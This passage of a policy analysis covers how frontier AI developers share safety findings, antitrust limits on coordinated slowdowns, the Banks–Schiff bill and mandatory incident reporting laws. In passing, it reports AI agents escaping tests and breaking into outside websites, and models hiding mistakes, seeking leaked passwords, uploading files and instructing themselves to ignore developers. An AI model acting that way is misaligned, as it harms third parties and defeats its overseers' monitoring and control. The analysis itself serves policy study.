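If the authority required tests and an audit that cost $10 million for each new model, the bill for one model would be 0.1% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. If large customers insisted on the certificate, the small developer would have to pay or lose them. The founders would also choose what the tests measure, and they could hardly avoid favouring tests for dangers they already know how to handle.

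A small developer could still gain from joining. It would get tests it could not afford to design, a certificate that customers recognise and perhaps its rivals' incident reports. In the earlier five-firm club, firm D gained 18.5 a year at a disclosure cost of 0.5 per finding. It would join if fees and testing cost it the equivalent of 10, but not if they cost 20. The founders have little reason to keep these costs low for D, because it brings only one finding a year and competes for their customers.

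Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with the founders and so has its own interest in the rules. But the founders could address much of his objection by publishing the entry criteria, setting fees by revenue, as Health-ISAC does, and letting an outsider hear appeals. Hassabis's board of independent experts would also help, if the founders keep it.

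### Meta, open models and two kinds of free-riding

Meta belongs to the Forum's exchange but is not one of the new body's three founders. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Leaving Meta out would stop it from free-riding on members' incident reports, but it would also cost the members whatever Meta could tell them.

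Excluding a firm from the body does not stop it from free-riding on its rivals' caution. If the members each hold back a new model for three months of testing, an outsider can release its own model at once and win customers in the meantime. The outsider also benefits if the members' tests prevent an accident. The members can stop this only if the rules bind every firm, which may be one reason they first wanted a federal body.

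Two rules that would be reasonable for a company that runs its models on its own servers could together shut out developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot see how people use the copies, so they could not comply with a rule that every member must report misuse each month. They also could not comply with a rule that members must be able to switch off a dangerous model, because they have no way to do so once people have downloaded it.

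These developers would also get less from some findings. If a member reports a new jailbreak, a closed developer can block it the same day on its own service, while an open developer's main option is to fix its next model. A leak of the report would hurt the open developer's users more, since old copies would stay vulnerable. But outside researchers can examine an open model's weights without asking permission. A give-to-get rule that counted only confidential reports would give the developer no credit for this access and might label it a free-rider.

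### Why antitrust law treats a warning and a slowdown differently

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as *per se* violations, without that inquiry.

Courts usually judge the sharing of information about hazards under the rule of reason. If firm A tells firm B how A's agents escaped from a test, B can fix its own tests, postpone its next model or do nothing. Each firm still decides alone what to sell and when. Unlike Agri Stats's reports, an account of an escape is of little use for setting prices. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presumes that existing law permits firms to share some information about AI security risks.

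If A and B agree that neither will release a model before June, customers of both firms have to wait, and neither firm risks losing them to the other. The agreement works by suspending competition between the firms, even if the motive is just as sincere and the delay prevents a worse accident than any warning could. Just Security's article warns that a court could treat coordinated limits on release as a restraint on output, and potentially as a *per se* violation.

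A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, and the Court replied that a firm cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

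A developer can warn its rivals and invite them to slow down in the same message. If it writes that its new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks and that it will hold the model back until March, rivals can prepare for the danger, but they also learn that they can delay their own releases without falling behind. An exchange can avoid most of this problem by removing release dates and product plans from reports.

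A standards body can't easily separate testing requirements from release timing. If its standard requires tests that take 90 days, every member has in effect agreed to a 90-day delay. Government reviews raise the same problem. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. A firm that wanted to offer 60 days might fear falling behind its rivals unless they did the same, but agreeing with them to do so could be illegal.

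Antitrust law also affects how a club can punish free-riders, because competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a firm may be running an illegal boycott. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. The Court said a cooperative would be in a weaker legal position if it had market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. So if customers or insurers required membership of the standards body, expulsion would be a stronger deterrent to free-riding but harder to defend in court.

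### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A companion bill with supporters from both parties followed in the House the same day. The Senate bill would exempt two activities from antitrust law, on different terms.

| | Sharing a hazard | Agreeing to slow down |
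|---|---|---|
| What firms may do | Exchange information or assistance about a listed risk | Agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a listed risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | Written notice beforehand, giving the risk and the scope of the restriction |
| Who has to prove the purpose | The firms | The firms |
| Explicit bar on price-fixing and boycotts | Yes | No |

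The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by countries such as China, and AI that escapes human oversight, including through deception. A misaligned model would therefore probably qualify, although this is unclear from the Forum's own categories.

In both cases, only an insubstantial part of the firms' conduct may serve another purpose. This could be a problem for sharing findings about training, which often improve a rival's product as well as its safety. Recipients must also have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

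Firms must give notice of a slowdown but do not have to wait for approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall. A price-fixing deal presented as a delay would probably fail the purpose test, but the bill explicitly rules out price-fixing only for information sharing.

The sponsors have said much more about the sharing clause than about agreements to delay AI. The announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes sharing threat information and coordinating defences against Chinese espionage, but never mentions such agreements. The one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), refers only to advance notice of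 "any coordinated action".

The delay clause also became more explicit as the text developed. Ten days before the July 23 bill, the two senators had proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the July 23 bill protects agreements to delay. Ashley Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation.

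Even if it became law, the bill would reduce only the antitrust risk of sharing safety information. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is not an antitrust case, and the bill would not stop a state from suing over a similar incident or demanding the findings that one firm had sent another. The bill would exempt notices of planned delays from public records requests, but this would not protect a firm that admitted a mistake to its rivals.

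### The lawsuit and the request for a broader exemption

On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the call the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

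The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to develop regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This makes part of their evidence awkward, because the July statement they cite from senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the executives' replies amounted to an agreement, since rivals can publicly express the same opinion without making a deal.

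Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in the essay and wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the labs. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration compared the request to digging a moat, business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors out.

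### Whether the law needs to change

Opponents of an antitrust exemption argue that courts can already distinguish useful cooperation from a cartel. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November agreed, though many wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute if changes in technology make it outdated. Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. But the Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would view a law that protected only the sharing of information about hazards.

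The best argument for protecting sharing is that company lawyers block conversations that a court would probably allow. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and a business review can take months. The Forum's director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article points out that agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. Private plaintiffs brought the September lawsuit. The article's writers, who had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, also concede that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

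Without clear antitrust protection, a member that withholds a finding to protect its lead can blame its lawyers, and the other members can't check whether that is the real reason. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, argues that companies would lose this "excuse for staying silent" if it passed.

The cybersecurity precedent suggests that legal protection will have only a modest effect, since it can make sharing safer but gives firms no reason to contribute. In 2014 the agencies said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 2015. The volume shared through the government's own programme still collapsed when one large contributor stopped.

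Critics see the request for an exemption as a way to protect the companies already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". If the three leading developers agreed to a six-month pause, none would have to worry about another overtaking it, but a challenger that joined would lose six months it needed to catch up. The leaders would also decide when a risk was serious enough for a pause, and they might be most inclined to call one just before a rival's release. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

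This criticism is much weaker when applied to sharing information about hazards. A closed exchange could still give its members an advantage, and the bill would not require them to admit anyone, but smaller developers could set up their own exchange under the same protection. Congress could pass only the sharing clause and require developers to get a public authority's approval before any coordinated slowdown.

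## Whether mandatory incident reporting weakens voluntary sharing

An antitrust exemption would only allow AI developers to share safety findings, while a legal duty to report incidents requires them to disclose something, though to an authority and not to their rivals. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a badly designed duty would make its members share less with each other. Supporters of a duty reply that a voluntary system doesn't guarantee that developers will share anything.

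### How a legal duty changes the incentive to share

A reporting duty raises the cost of disclosure, and so weakens a club, if telling rivals about a finding can trigger a report or a lawsuit. But it can also lower the cost of sharing other findings. Suppose disclosing a finding costs 1.2, the level at which the earlier club of five firms collapsed, and 0.9 of that is legal exposure that begins as soon as an authority knows. If the firm has to report the finding anyway, it bears the 0.9 whether or not it tells its rivals, so telling them adds only 0.3. All five firms would gain from sharing at that cost. A duty may therefore encourage firms to share incidents it clearly covers and discourage them from sharing incidents it might cover.

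The club also has less to offer if the authority publishes what it learns. Suppose half of all findings become public this way. Firm A, which supplied 10 findings to the club and received 10, now supplies 5 and receives 5. If each finding received is worth 1 and each disclosure costs 0.5, A's net gain falls from 5 to 2.5. A would still share, but it would leave if the club charged dues of 3 a year.

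Firms may also treat compliance as enough and see no reason to write a fuller account for competitors once they have filed the required form. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that reporting could become an administrative formality.

However, a reporting duty can force every firm, including those outside the club, to disclose a minimum, which limits how much a free-rider can hide. The threat of a stricter law can also persuade firms to share voluntarily in the hope of avoiding it, though each firm may leave the sharing to others. Suppose a new law would cost each of five firms 10, and one firm's sharing makes the law 2 percentage points less likely. The group's expected gain is 1, but the firm that shares gains only 0.2, so it would not share if disclosure cost it 0.5.

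### Compulsory credit registers and private bureaus

Lending has the longest record of mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing side by side. Some countries have a public credit register, usually run by the central bank, which works like a credit bureau except that lenders must report their loans to it. The register combines each borrower's debts and returns the totals to the lenders.

Jappelli and Pagano (1999), in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, sent questionnaires to central banks and private bureaus in 49 countries. Of the 46 central banks that answered, 19 ran a public register of loans. The registers covered every loan above a minimum size, which ranged from zero in several Latin American countries to about $1.7 million in Germany, but gave little detail about each one. Private bureaus had more detail but less complete coverage.

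In the 40 countries with enough data, bank lending to the private sector averaged 31% of national income where lenders shared nothing and about 67% where they shared information of any kind. Lenders also tend to share more in richer countries with better courts. After allowing for this, Jappelli and Pagano still linked sharing to extra lending worth more than 20% of national income in their main estimates. The effect did not differ significantly between private and compulsory sharing.

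They then asked whether governments set up registers where private bureaus had failed to appear. A private bureau already existed in about 29% of the countries with a register and 65% of those without one. In their statistical model, an existing bureau made a register about 40 percentage points less likely. (One sentence of the article has the bureau *raising* the probability, but the coefficient is negative and the conclusion agrees with it.)

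This shows that voluntary sharing may prevent a compulsory scheme, which supports the idea that firms can share to avoid stricter laws. It doesn't show whether a compulsory scheme drives out voluntary sharing. The starting dates that Jappelli and Pagano collected provide some evidence on that question.

| Country | Public register began | First private bureau began |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1964 | 1997 |
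| Italy | 1964 | 1990 |
| Peru | 1968 | 1995 |
| Chile | 1975 | 1990 |
| Spain | 1983 | 1994 |

In all five countries, lenders formed or joined a private bureau although they already had to report to the state. The registers may have delayed the bureaus, which came 11 to 33 years later, but did not make them pointless. Italy's register left out healthy loans below about $86,000, so a bureau still had many smaller borrowers to cover. Chile's register passed its data to a private bureau. France had a register and no bureau, but Jappelli and Pagano attribute this absence to strict privacy law.

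Lenders that report to a loan register get the pooled data back, but most incident reporting systems don't return data in this way. If an authority collects safety reports and returns nothing, developers need a sharing club as much as they did before.

### The hospital privilege and the state reports outside it

American hospitals have the clearest experience of a voluntary exchange colliding with a legal duty. In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress tried to get hospitals to discuss their mistakes by keeping the discussions out of court. It works in four steps:

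1. A hospital signs up with a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body that the federal government has listed for the purpose.
2. It collects accounts of errors and near misses in a separate internal system and sends them to the organisation.
3. The organisation compares them with accounts from other hospitals and sends back advice.
4. Federal law treats this material as privileged, so a patient who sues normally cannot obtain it or use it as evidence.

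The privilege does not cover medical charts or other records that exist separately from this system. About half of the states also require hospitals to report certain serious events, and a hospital might write one account of an error for both this system and the state. It is difficult to decide whether the privilege covers that account.

Kentucky's Supreme Court faced this in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), after a patient died following spinal surgery at a university hospital. Her estate wanted an incident report from the hospital's patient safety system. State rules required hospitals to keep incident reports, and the court held that the federal privilege did not protect the information those reports normally contain. A document that a hospital had prepared for a confidential exchange could therefore be obtained by people suing the hospital, which is the outcome the Forum now fears for AI developers.

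The same court reduced the risk two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. It ruled that if a hospital meets its state duties through other records, a judge has no reason to search its patient safety system for missing information. Federal guidance from May 2016 was similar, advising hospitals to keep the records they need for state duties separate from those in their patient safety systems.

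Courts elsewhere continued to disagree about the boundary. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover reports required by state law. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. In 2024 a federal appeals court was more protective in another Florida case, *In re BayCare Medical Group*, ruling that a hospital need not create a document solely for a Patient Safety Organization to keep it privileged.

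Many hospitals joined despite these disputes. The federal health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Of those, 97% considered it valuable. Federal law also gave many of them a reason to join, because insurers selling plans on the public marketplaces can contract with a larger hospital only if it uses such an organisation or an approved alternative. Comparing participation in states with and without a reporting duty would therefore be a better test of crowding out than the national total.

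The state duties themselves led to little disclosure. In 2012 the inspector general estimated that about 12% of the harmful events in its national sample met a state's requirements for reporting, but hospitals had reported only 1% of the sample, or roughly one in twelve of the events the law covered. Events went unreported mainly because the hospitals' own systems had failed to identify most of them as incidents, rather than because hospitals concealed them.

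An AI developer could fail in the same way, because it can report an escaped agent only if its monitoring detects the escape. Anthropic's oldest break-in went undetected for about six months.

### What Congress protected in cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies that share cyber threat information much wider protection. A company that follows the act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, cannot be sued for sharing or receiving indicators of attack. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and the shared material from public records requests. If a company shares indicators with the federal government, regulators may not use them to bring an enforcement action over its lawful activities.

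That last rule addresses the Forum's concern almost exactly, because it separates helping other firms from reporting to a regulator. The government's own indicator programme collapsed despite the rule, and the new reporting duty described below cannot have been the cause, because it did not yet apply.

The act was due to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in mid-November, first until the end of January and later until September 30, 2026. If the sharing centres published how many indicators members sent before, during and after the six-week gap, outsiders could see how much the legal protection mattered.

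In 2022, Congress added a reporting duty through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once the federal cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect, companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care will have to report a substantial cyber incident to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, but later delayed its target for the final version to May 2026.

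The 2022 act also includes protections for those who report. Plaintiffs cannot use a report as evidence, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on one. The agency must share anonymised lessons with the private sector, including the sharing centres. If this system works, a bank that never contributes to FS-ISAC will still have to report the facts of its worst incidents, and other banks may hear about them.

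A reporting duty that starts with substantial harm leaves near misses to voluntary sharing, including much of what the centres exchange every day, such as the address of a server used in a failed attack. Even for the events the duty covers, a firm can meet the deadline with a vague or last-minute account, which is why Mermoud and colleagues advised against compulsion after their Swiss survey.

### When AI developers have to report

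California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out the reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the laws' reporting timelines, which differ a good deal.

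| | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents, including major harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

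California's definition has four parts:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

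An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the definition. The deception clause is more open to argument, because OpenAI's agents did get around the limits of their test. But a lawyer would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

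The law's purpose may also explain the gap. Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), present incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but the break-in happened during testing inside the company. European rules were broader in this case, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

Rival developers learn little from incident reports made to California. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Other developers are not listed as recipients, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Developers can read the anonymised annual summary described in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, but if one of them reported an escape in February, its rivals might not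 learn until a year later that somebody had reported one.

The state also has trouble telling whether a developer has reported everything. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might consider cheaper than the lawsuit that could follow an honest report.

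### Where the Forum and its critics disagree

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned against designing an exchange that "inadvertently" triggers reporting obligations, because companies would then rationally limit what they share. The Forum also argued that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that short deadlines would force firms to explain an incident before they understood it.

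Under California's law, a developer's duty to report an incident depends on what happened, not on whether it told other firms. But telling them makes it much harder to deny knowing about the incident. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and a message to the other members would be dated evidence of when the developer knew and would create several witnesses.

Receiving a finding could have legal consequences too. If a member learns how a rival's agents escaped, searches its own records and finds an escape that meets the definition, it has 15 days to report an incident it would otherwise never have known about. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against searching, which would defeat the purpose of sharing the finding. Companies may still search despite this risk. Anthropic did so after OpenAI's July statement and published what it found.

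GovAI's September brief recommends greatly expanding the law to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary reporting. Both want companies to report early and candidly, but they disagree about whether companies will do so without a legal duty.

GovAI also proposes to pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports, and to make sure that other developers hear the lessons. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested shielding developers from liability arising from their reports and penalising deliberate or negligent misreporting. Together, these measures would address much of the Forum's objection. A safe harbour has to be narrow, or a company could report an accident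 mainly to escape responsibility for it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026; lead writer Scott Singer) takes a position between the two. It defends SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how to sort incoming reports is a problem to solve early. Several contributors have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the outcome, including one at Anthropic and one at the California office that receives the reports.

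British MPs were more sceptical of relying on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The country's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee wrote that this does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. In September the committee had asked four developers whether they would accept a duty to report a much wider range of events than California requires: deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards and signs that human control was failing.

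The Forum has the better argument about design, and the Kentucky hospital case shows that its worry is realistic. Its argument for leaving near misses to voluntary sharing is weaker, because it depends on members sharing them, and the Forum has not published how many they share. Mandatory reporting could also fail, as it did in American hospitals, if developers never detect the incidents.

Neither approach covers what outside users do with open models on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread, and calls for independent reporting of such incidents.

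### OpenAI's published incidents

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and published a procedure for disclosing more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for leaked passwords to other services and uploaded files to public websites. In one case, a model summarizing its own work included instructions to itself to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

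Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can appeal to senior managers.

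The incidents caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so no law appears to have required most of this disclosure. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and hoped that its reports would inform future standards and regulations. A company that helps set a standard early may get one it finds acceptable.

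The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, so OpenAI had left it unpublished for about eleven months, and SB 53 had been in force for more than eight of them. OpenAI began publishing regularly only after Hugging Face had exposed the break-in and outsiders had started asking what else had happened. This scrutiny seems to have done more to prompt disclosure than SB 53, whose reporting threshold was too high to apply. Better monitoring may also have made old incidents easier for OpenAI to find, and its own staff may have pushed for openness.

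Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October. If the figures in California's complaint are right, the state's subpoena brought out far more incidents than OpenAI's procedure did. But any rival could read the published cases, while investigators could keep the subpoenaed accounts confidential.

Victims can exert similar pressure without a regulator. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how agents tested by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Neely thinks each behaved well because it knew the other would publish. This pressure is unlikely to help much when an incident stays inside one company.

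Openness can also lead to stricter demands. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. The federal practices published the day after that appointment were still voluntary. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

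According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for firms that report critical incidents. Such a policy would not bind California or private plaintiffs.

### Evidence that would settle the question for AI

Researchers could compare hospitals in states with different reporting laws, but they cannot do that with AI developers because the same few companies operate in California, New York and Europe, so every new law affects them all at once. Comparing incident counts before and after a law would also mislead, since developers are improving their monitoring and will find more incidents regardless of the law.

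A better comparison would use findings that the law treats differently. Jailbreaks found in the laboratory rarely trigger a mandatory report, while an escaped agent might. Suppose the Forum's members shared 20 jailbreaks and 20 escapes (including near-escapes) in the year before New York's law takes effect, and 24 jailbreaks and 12 escapes in the year after. If sharing of both would have grown at the same rate without the law, members should have shared 24 escapes, and the shortfall of 12 would be evidence that the law crowded out voluntary sharing. If they shared 36 escapes instead, the law would seem to have encouraged sharing.

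With numbers this small, one company's change of policy could produce either result. An independent auditor would need to see how many incidents each developer knew about internally. If a firm found 10 incidents and shared 8 in the first year, then found 40 and shared 12 the next, the number shared would rise by half while the proportion fell from 80% to 30%.

The auditor should also record when each finding reached the club and when it reached an authority. If members still usually warned each other first under the new law, mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing would be working together. If warnings began to arrive only after the official report, or in vaguer, lawyer-approved terms, voluntary sharing would have weakened even if the number of warnings had not fallen.

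California's lawsuit offers an earlier test. OpenAI's public procedure, which stated deadlines, had been in place for two months when the state sued on November 16. If OpenAI now publishes fewer incidents, or publishes them later, even though its staff flag as many as before, that would support the Forum's warning about legal exposure. OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing how many cases its staff flag each month and how many are on each track.
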